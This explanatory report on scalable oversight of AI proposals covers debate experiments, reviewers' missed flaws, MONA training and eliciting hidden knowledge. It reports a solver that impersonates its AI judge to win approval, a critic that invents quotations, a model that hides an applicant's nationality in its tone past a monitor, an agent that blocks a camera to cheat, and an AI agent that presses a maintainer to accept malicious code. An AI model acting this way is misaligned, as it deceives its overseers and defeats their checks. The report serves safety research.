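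The successful critics pointed to something the judge could check, such as an input on which the program failed. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it. Letting the two AIs reply to each other added almost nothing beyond the critic's opening statement. These conclusions are tentative because the experiment had only five pairings. The critic was also free to agree with the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about a critic or defender that is trying to mislead.

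Elasky and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which AI critics also helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. Running the code usually shows that a reported bug doesn't exist, but the coolant panel has no equally easy way to check a false warning about year thirty.

### Judges who already have an opinion

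Overseers often already have opinions about the proposals they review, unlike judges asked about a story they have never heard of. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific factual claims were true after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side.

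Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while accuracy fell from 61 to 60 per cent with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

The 60 per cent average for single advisers combines two very different results. Judges ended up right about 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, but only about 37 per cent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. About half of the judges who started with the correct answer and then heard an adviser argue against it gave it up. An overseer who hears only from the AI behind a catastrophic proposal is in the same position as those judges, so the average would be a poor guide to that overseer's chances of recognising the proposal as bad.

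Carro and colleagues tested people with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The five experiments produced 507 human judgements.

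Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate, and fell from 51 to 49 per cent after a conversation with a single adviser. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 58 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The two groups also started at different levels. A debate that only confused judges into guessing would have raised their accuracy from 41 to about 50 per cent, whereas guessing would not have raised the other group's accuracy, which was already 51 per cent.

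| Experiment | What human judges lacked | Right after debate | Right after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expert knowledge of COVID-19 | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of an unfamiliar technology | 58% | 49% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate with debate in every row, which is fairly good evidence that hearing both sides helps people. Their accuracy with debate varied much more than this gain did. It was lowest where judges had existing opinions to overcome and debaters had no hidden text to quote, although the experiments also differed in their questions, debaters and judges.

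Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges. When groups of people voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, a lone dissenter who was right switched to the majority's answer more often than one who was wrong. The opposite happened in panels of different models. An overseeing panel might therefore do better if its members vote before they talk.

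AI judges gained less than people did. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 85 to 90 per cent, when it judged without an assigned opinion. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Developers who replace human judges with AI to save time can't assume that debate will help AI judges as much as it helped people.

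### What happens when debaters train against a judge

In most of these experiments the debaters were ordinary models following instructions, but a model trained against a judge can learn what that judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can protect the judge from being exploited in this way. They trained an AI to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge didn't have the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

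Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments written as if by the judge, claimed that problems were flawed and used authoritative language. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained such impersonations. The judge approved more and more answers while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic rewarded for the solver's losses, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its skill. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers.

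The critic also created problems. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote very long critiques and persuaded the judge to reject almost everything. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which worked but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default, unless something restrains the players. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to quibble with them because it received no reward for agreeing. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made that judge more accurate, though the solver answered partly with capital letters and accusations.

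In one of their smaller tests, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers available. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. The judge often remained unconvinced of errors that the critic could recognise. If human overseers behaved like this judge, a critic that found every fatal flaw would still sometimes fail to convince them.

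### What happens as the gap in ability grows

The objection hypothesis is supposed to hold however far the AI is ahead of the people who judge it, so the trend matters more than any single result. Engels and colleagues studied the trend in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games between AI models in which a weaker side tries to oversee a stronger one. The games were debate, a war game, the party game Mafia and a contest to hide a back door in computer code. The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. In an ordinary two-player game, a player whose rating is D points lower wins with probability

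1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

A player 200 points behind wins about 24 per cent of the time, and one 400 points behind about 9 per cent. Elasky and colleagues report that debate gave the overseer the best chance of the four games at a given gap. But in every game, the overseer's chance fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

One response is nested oversight, in which people oversee a slightly stronger AI, which oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps make each stage easier but require more stages, each of which can fail. If each stage independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, five stages all succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

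Saunders and colleagues found that larger models are better critics, which might help judges keep up as AI improves. But they also found that larger models' own work is harder to criticise. More capable AI could therefore make oversight easier or harder, depending on which effect grows faster.

The gap in ability may also matter less than the quality of the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models against AI judges and found that judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less thoroughly, but twelve pairings were too few to separate this from the effect of the gap. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges don't fit that pattern neatly, since they presumably faced the widest gap and still benefited.

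None of these experiments involves an AI far beyond every human in the subject under debate. Researchers would find it hard to score such an experiment, because they would need a way to learn the right answers without relying on human experts.

### Why a good average is not enough

An overseer in a high-stakes setting needs to know how often the worst proposals get through, and average accuracy on test questions, even when high, is a poor guide to that. Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95 per cent sure of their answer after a debate were right 88 per cent of the time. If a panel with the same record approved only proposals it was at least 95 per cent sure about, roughly one approval in eight would still be a mistake on questions like these. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of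 the time.

The experiments are also too small to reveal rare failures. Even if the judges had been right in all 154 of Michael and colleagues' human debates, the researchers could have been 95 per cent confident only that the error rate was below about 2 per cent. An AI that could choose which of those 154 questions to put to the judge would pick one of the roughly 25 that the judges got wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the average case, since their debaters had to defend whichever statement they received. Michael and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a dishonest strategy that reliably defeats honest debaters may exist, and that their human debaters may not have found it.

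The need for known answers creates another bias, because researchers choose questions on which careful readers agree and so leave out the disputed cases where judges would struggle most. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Even so, some errors remain. Elasky's team report in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that they abandoned several popular test sets because too many of the official answers were wrong.

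In most of the experiments with human judges, the judges also know that exactly one of the two answers is right, which no real overseer knows. They can then win by choosing the less suspicious argument. The coolant panel has no guarantee that anything is wrong with the product. Suppose that a judge is right 88 per cent of the time about both good and catastrophic proposals, and that one of 10,000 proposals is catastrophic. The judge would reject about 1,200 good proposals and still have a 12 per cent chance of approving the catastrophic one.

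### An experiment aimed at the hypothesis

A more direct test would use pairs of nearly identical proposals, one with a fatal flaw and one without, like the harmful and harmless coolants. Researchers would need to be able to find out whether each proposal is flawed by running it, as they could with software or a plan for managing a simulated power grid or water supply. Judges would not know how many of the proposals were flawed. Groups of judges with similar skills and the same deadline would then review the proposals under different conditions.

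| What the judges have | What their verdicts measure |
|---|---|
| The flawed proposal alone | Whether people recognise the danger unaided |
| An explanation by the person who planted the flaw | Whether an objection exists that works on these judges |
| The best objection from a critic who doesn't know the flaw | Whether a critic can find such an objection in time |
| The critic's objection and the strongest reply | Whether the objection survives a defence |
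| The sound twin, with the best objection to it and the reply | How often good proposals fail |

After each verdict, the judges would explain the objection in their own words and predict what would happen if one detail of the proposal changed. This would distinguish judges who didn't understand the objection from those who understood it but didn't believe it.

Suppose judges reject 15 of 100 flawed proposals unaided, 92 when the planter explains the flaw, 60 when they rely on the critic instead, and 41 after the reply to the critic. Most of the failures would then occur because the critic missed the flaw or failed to defend the objection, and better critics might prevent many of them. The eight proposals that pass even after the planter's explanation would matter most for the objection hypothesis. The planter may have explained those flaws badly, so researchers could have other teachers explain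 them and allow more time. They could also include flaws that take progressively longer to verify, as the respondent on Wentworth's post proposed, and see whether more proposals pass despite an explanation.

People can only plant flaws that they can think of. A stronger test would have an AI much stronger than the judges search for proposals that fail in the simulation but that judges approve even after hearing the true reason for the failure. Researchers would report how many attempts the AI needs to find one, and whether that number grows as the critics improve. One confirmed case would refute the hypothesis for those judges and that deadline, provided that nobody could find an explanation that changed the judges' minds. A long search without success would be encouraging, but a stronger AI might still find a case.

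## How often do experts miss serious flaws in real work?

Experts often miss serious flaws, even in their own field. Nobody knows the overall rate, because people can only count a missed flaw once someone has found it. But when people recheck work that has passed review, they sometimes find faults in a third or more of it.

### Test questions that had already passed review

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, originally estimated that 7 per cent of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a faulty marking program, as it recalled in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.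 By June it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42 per cent, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of these errors may have been too small to count in the original estimate, but fatal errors alone seem to have been nearly five times as common as Epoch AI first thought.

A reader quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noticed that a formula in the first public example problem made no sense. Apparently nobody had reported the error before. The problem's author agreed as soon as he looked into it.

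Something similar happened with SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in which an AI's code has to pass tests that the AI can't see. OpenAI recommended it to other developers in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* led it to estimate that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each of these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken. The audit did not examine the other 445 tasks this closely, so the true number could be higher.

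Some tests required details that were not in the instructions, so they failed correct programs. Others checked so little that an unfinished program could pass. The first fault is like an overseer raising a false alarm, and the second is like an overseer missing bad work. The engineers reported the second fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while the agents reported it in 4.1 per cent.

Even when someone finds and explains a flaw, the people responsible may not respond. A programmer quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole benchmark and concluded that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. He reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

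Published research also contains many errors that reviewers missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI papers and counted an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, just over half of them mathematical. That count depends on the checker's accuracy, and many mistakes don't change a paper's main conclusion.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an AI model it had not released. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the other results might contain errors.

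The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One paper had a wrong plus or minus sign, which ruined its central argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. Infobae credits outside experts with noticing, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit. A wrong sign is easy to understand, but it takes an expert to see how much depends on it.

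Finding out how many errors remain will take much longer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. If an expert needs one week to check each manuscript carefully, checking all 722 would take one person about 15 years. OpenAI estimated that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

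Lean reduces this work but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to check the translation into formal terms. Epoch AI admits in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* that its translations of problems into Lean may contain errors.

Reviewers may also look for the wrong kinds of mistake. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, helped run First Proof, a test in which AI systems tried to prove ten research-level results. He found the answers hard to check because they contained errors that, he said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, nobody who knew what all the words meant would make. An expert who has learned from human work where proofs tend to fail may skip the step where an AI went wrong. OpenAI was confident in one of its own First Proof answers that experts later judged incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI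 model revises proof claim*.

One of the 722 manuscripts comes closer to being something an expert could not understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so hard to understand that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. His reaction is not evidence that the mathematics is beyond human understanding, since he might have understood a clearer account.

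### Code that someone meant to be harmful

The xz Utils backdoor of 2024 was deliberate, unlike the errors in these test questions and proofs, which were accidents as far as anyone knows. Xz Utils is a free file-compression program that many computers running the Linux operating system depend on. A contributor using the name Jia Tan made useful improvements for about two years, gained the trust of the volunteer who ran the project, and became a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. Jia Tan could then publish new versions without close review by anyone else. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a hidden way into other people's computers, and several Linux distributors included them in their test editions.

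Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases. He was measuring the speed of a database, not reviewing xz Utils, when he noticed that remote logins to his computer were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the compression program and published a warning on 29 March. Specialists needed more time to work out exactly how the backdoor operated, but the objection was clear at once, because a program for compressing files should not interfere with logins.

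Of these cases, this one most clearly shows the difference between an objection existing and someone finding it. Distributors acted within hours of hearing the objection, so they had no trouble understanding or believing it. They heard it only because the attacker's code happened to be slow and Freund was curious enough to investigate. A more efficient backdoor might have spread to far more machines.

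Reviewers sometimes stop malicious code before it takes effect. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and that he refused. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a maintainer who unknowingly accepted such code would not have reported it.

### Reviewers who know the question best

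In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents had six days, 3,000 dollars' worth of access to the model and additional computing for experiments. The people who reviewed the agents' work were unusually well prepared, because they had written the original papers and spent months on the same questions.

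Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper relied on examples that seemed hand-picked. In the other, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Anyone can follow that objection, but it took someone familiar with the subject to see how many possibilities the agent hadn't tested.

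AI reviewers had raised many of the same faults while the agents were working. They listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An overseer who receives forty equally prominent objections may also struggle to find the one that matters. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, so it may reject everything.

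The experiment gives only limited support for human judgement. It involved just two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. The agents also weren't trying to deceive anyone, as far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell, and showed no sign of having hidden or misrepresented results. The papers were poor enough that a less expert reviewer might have rejected them too.

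Ordinary reviewers have far less preparation. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021 it sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. The committees also judged interest and originality, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that someone missed an error.

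### More work than reviewers can read

AI can make reviewing worse simply by increasing the amount of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

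The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
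| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in the same period of 2026. Roughly 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without writing anything.

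He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a quick repair than with a new feature. The company may therefore have lost little by reviewing less. But these measures cover short periods and miss many defects, and a fault like the coolant's would not appear in them for years. The review figures are also trends at one company unusually keen on AI, so other causes may have contributed.

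Reviewers who are short of time look for shortcuts, and AI is making one of the most common ones unreliable. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers have long treated a thorough, well-written paper as a sign of careful work. That was reasonable when good writing took months, but one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a whole round of reviewing. He recommends that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. The coolant's 400-page dossier would reassure a panel as a well-written paper does, and would be just as poor a guide to the product's safety.

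### Too hard to understand, or not looked at closely?

Nearly all the confirmed flaws in these cases were ones people could have understood, but nobody examined the right part of the work closely enough. Programmers can see that a test requires something the instructions left out, and mathematicians can see that a sign is wrong. In the xz case, people who had never read the code understood the danger from a short warning. Flaws missed because no human could understand them would count against the objection hypothesis. The cases therefore fit the claim that serious flaws usually have an understandable objection, but they give little reason to expect that reviewers will find it unaided.

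More reviewers would help, because different people notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals, pairs of human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for pairs of AI reviewers. A second AI reviewer may therefore reveal fewer new flaws than a second person would, although most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

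But the record of known flaws is a biased sample. Flaws that nobody can understand would mostly be missing from it, whether they were rare or common. Wentworth made the same argument about the lack of counter-examples.

Comparing reviewers can reveal part of what they miss. Suppose two people review the same work separately. The first finds a flaws, the second finds b, and m flaws are on both lists. If all flaws are equally easy to find and the reviewers work independently, the total number is roughly

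a × b / m.

If two reviewers each find 20 flaws and 10 of those are the same, the estimated total is 40. They have found 30 between them, which would leave about 10 undiscovered. But if the work also contains 60 flaws that neither could notice, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40.

Such flaws could come to light only through their effects, as the xz backdoor did when it slowed down Freund's logins.

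## What should overseers do with a proposal they cannot judge?

Overseers usually approve a proposal when nobody has raised a convincing objection to it. If some catastrophic proposals have no objection that people can understand, overseers who keep doing this will eventually approve one. They can make that less likely, but only by taking longer to decide or by rejecting some good proposals.

### Reversing the burden of proof

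Overseers could instead reject every proposal that doesn't come with a case for its safety that they can understand. Let D be the set of defences that the judge can understand in the time available, and let J(p, d) be the judge's verdict on proposal p after hearing a defence d and the critic's answer.

| Rule | When the rule is safe | When the rule is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Approve unless an objection succeeds | ∀p ∈ C ∃o ∈ O: J(p, o) = reject | Few good proposals fall to a mistaken objection. |
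| Reject unless a defence succeeds | ∀p ∈ C ∀d ∈ D: J(p, d) = reject | For enough good proposals g, ∃d ∈ D: J(g, d) = approve. |

Under the reversed rule, overseers can stop a catastrophic proposal even if nobody can give them an objection they understand. If a product's safety depends on a hidden coin, nobody can show that the coin landed heads, so the panel rejects the product however it landed. The judge must still never accept a false defence. A strict judge can come close to that, for example by accepting only computer-checked proofs and tests that an independent laboratory has repeated. But a stricter judge also rejects more good proposals.

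The AI might offer a defence of this kind for the harmless coolant by showing that at least half of each of its sixty compounds decays every year, so none ever builds up to more than twice the amount that leaks in a year. A laboratory could then grow crops in soil containing that much of all sixty at once. The panel can follow this without reading the dossier, and the harmful coolant would fail once somebody measured how fast its compounds decay. If the measurements take longer than three weeks, the panel says no until they are ready.

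Many good proposals will have no such defence, because showing that a plan is safe means ruling out every way it could go wrong. If only 3,000 of 9,999 good proposals have one, the reversed rule blocks the other 6,999 to stop one catastrophe.

Yudkowsky would reply that the remaining 3,000 are too weak to matter. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he compares asking for systems that are weak enough to be safe but can still do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". He thinks an AI that does better alignment research than people is dangerous however narrow it is, because the work itself is so powerful. He also says that if modest help such as literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending at least 50 million dollars on it.

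Shah answered with examples of AI help that he thought was both useful and understandable. In one, an AI assistant searches for inputs that make another AI behave badly. People don't have to understand how the assistant found an input, because they can see what the other AI does with it. Developers can then use those inputs to train or test the other AI. Yudkowsky said he could think of sixty ideas for making AI systems more transparent, of which perhaps three would work, and he still expected the world to end. Shah thought such tools would reduce the risk significantly, and that the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wasn't convinced that this was the real disagreement. As Soares understood him, Yudkowsky had always counted these tools as part of the plan, but they didn't address the problems that worried him.

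This dispute is about whether AI can save the world from careless developers. A regulator who only wants better coolants can benefit from the 3,000 proposals even if Yudkowsky is right. But the regulator's caution achieves little if another country approves the other 7,000 along with the catastrophic one.

### Steps that people can evaluate in advance

An overseer who can't follow a whole plan may still be able to judge its next step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training AI systems to plan ahead only in ways their overseers can follow. They call this method MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

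In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. It can therefore learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later trick possible. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

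Suppose an AI designs the coolant's field trial and earns a reward if the trial finds no contamination. With ordinary training, it may learn to place the instruments near the surface, because trials with shallow instruments find none. With MONA, a clean result doesn't reinforce that choice. The AI is rewarded for choosing a depth only if the overseer thinks the depth is sensible. Training therefore gives the AI no incentive to learn the trick, so the overseer doesn't need to notice it.

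Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small experiments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
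- **Loan decisions.** A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model decided about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
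- **A camera and two boxes.** A simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in both boxes.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the published data, that the agent in one version of the camera experiment cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training. After MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

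MONA prevents only tricks that need more than one step. An AI can still win approval for a single bad step by misleading the overseer, so the steps have to be small enough for people to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that is for an AI far more capable than people. MONA also doesn't correct the overseer's ignorance. If the overseer believes shallow instruments are best, the AI will learn to use them.

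MONA also prevents an AI from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of that move, so an AI trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of that time, because the risks were still too limited to justify losing such strategies.

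In practice, the overseer would often be another AI that has learned to imitate human approval. Heath tried this in the camera game. The best version never cheated, but it did what people wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training, since his runs had at most 3,072 steps and the original experiment had about a million. His experiment was a small pilot in a toy setting, so it is weak evidence about how much a realistic overseer would reduce performance.

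### Asking the AI what it knows

An AI may know that a proposal is harmful even if nobody can explain the harm to the panel. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report what it knows, including things people can't check. In the coolant case, the panel could ask the AI whether harvests will fail within fifty years. Nobody would have to think of the compound on page 212 or understand soil chemistry. If the panel had good reason to trust the answer, it could reject the proposal based on a warning of disaster alone, without an explanation.

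Getting an honest answer from the AI is difficult. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains why using two kinds of AI that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the AI itself believes, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Suppose the panel asks whether the compound has left the soil, and the AI knows that it is still there, one metre down. The direct translator says no, but the human simulator says yes, because a person who saw only the shallow readings would think so.

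Developers can reward an AI for right answers only when they know those answers, and on such questions both kinds of AI may do equally well. An AI could answer 10,000 training questions perfectly and still be a human simulator, and the developers would find out only on a question they couldn't check.

Researchers have made some progress in uncovering secrets that they themselves planted in models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Another AI then tried various techniques to discover the secret. The most effective was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue.

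Other researchers look inside the model or change its training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work that used simple measurements of a model's internal activity to recover correct answers when its stated answers were wrong. The paper's own method trains a second persona within the model to reveal the model's knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, from weak to strong, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

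The researchers already knew the planted secrets, so they could score the results. Success with such secrets is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same techniques would reveal knowledge that no person has. The techniques also can't help if the AI doesn't know about the danger. An AI that overlooked the build-up in the soil would honestly say that the harvests are safe.

### Trying a proposal on a small scale

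Overseers can learn about a proposal they don't understand by trying it on a small scale and watching what happens. Manheim and Homewood explain that people can rely on correcting errors afterwards only if the error is detected in time and the damage can be undone. A bank, for example, can reverse a fraudulent payment if it notices soon enough.

The laboratory could test the coolant by releasing thirty years' worth of leaks into a sealed greenhouse at once. The bacteria would die within weeks, and only the greenhouse would be lost. An ordinary one-year trial would show no harm. Other catastrophes are harder to test.

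| Proposal | What a small trial could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful coolant | Whether thirty years' worth of the compound kills soil bacteria | Harm that depends on the passing of time and not on the amount |
| Self-copying machines | Whether they copy themselves in a sealed laboratory | What happens if one gets out, since people may be unable to stop it |
| Permanent AI government | How the AI governs while people can still switch it off | How it governs once they can't |
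| Copying brains and destroying the originals | Whether the copies behave like the people they replace | Whether the copies have experiences |

Small trials also tend to miss rare accidents. Suppose a new kind of reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a disaster that nobody can stop. A trial of ten reactors for two years would have only about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If people then built 10,000 of them, a disaster in the first year would be almost certain.

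Yudkowsky argues that trial and error can't make a very powerful AI safe. In his extreme example, developers can't ask the AI for a billion nanotechnology designs, build them all and label the ones that wiped out humanity as bad, because nobody would survive the first such design to label it. They can train and test the AI on harmless tasks, but they have to hope that it behaves as well on dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects its abilities to carry over but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no particular reason to expect either success or failure.

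Developers should also be careful about rewarding an AI for trial results. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The AI under training went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in its tone, because that influenced the copy. An AI that learns from the results of greenhouse trials could similarly learn to design products that do well in greenhouses, whether or not they do well outside.

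### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, and a judge misses 1 per cent of catastrophic proposals and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good ones. That is much better than the human judges did in the debate experiments, but the judge still raises about 500 false alarms for each catastrophic proposal. If a panel spends a week on every rejected proposal, it will take nearly ten years to confirm one catastrophic proposal.

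After a million proposals, about 100 of them catastrophic, the chance that the judge has approved at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

To keep this chance below 1 per cent, the judge could miss only about one catastrophic proposal in 10,000. Researchers who wanted to be 95 per cent confident of that would have to see the judge catch about 30,000 catastrophic test proposals in a row.

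The 63 per cent figure assumes that missing one catastrophic proposal makes the judge no more likely to miss another, which may not be true. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the judge has a blind spot covering every catastrophic proposal, and that otherwise the judge misses none. The average miss rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of any wrong approval falls to 1 per cent. If the blind spot exists, though, the judge approves all 100 proposals. The miss rate can also rise if an AI learns what the judge overlooks. If it reaches 10 per cent and misses are independent, at least one wrong approval in 100 is practically certain.

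Independence matters just as much when overseers add a second judge. If either judge can reject a proposal and their mistakes are unrelated, the 63 per cent chance falls to about 1 per cent, although false alarms rise from about 500 per catastrophe to about 975. If both judges miss the same proposals, the chance remains 63 per cent. In his 2015 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky considered a person who checks something from ten angles and would normally catch a problem from at least one. He expected people's misses to be correlated, though he gave no data.

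Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who slip from reviewers who lack the understanding to notice a certain kind of failure. They write that further review can correct the slips but not the lack of understanding. Adding judges therefore helps least with the proposals that would refute the objection hypothesis.

### What the law and developers assume

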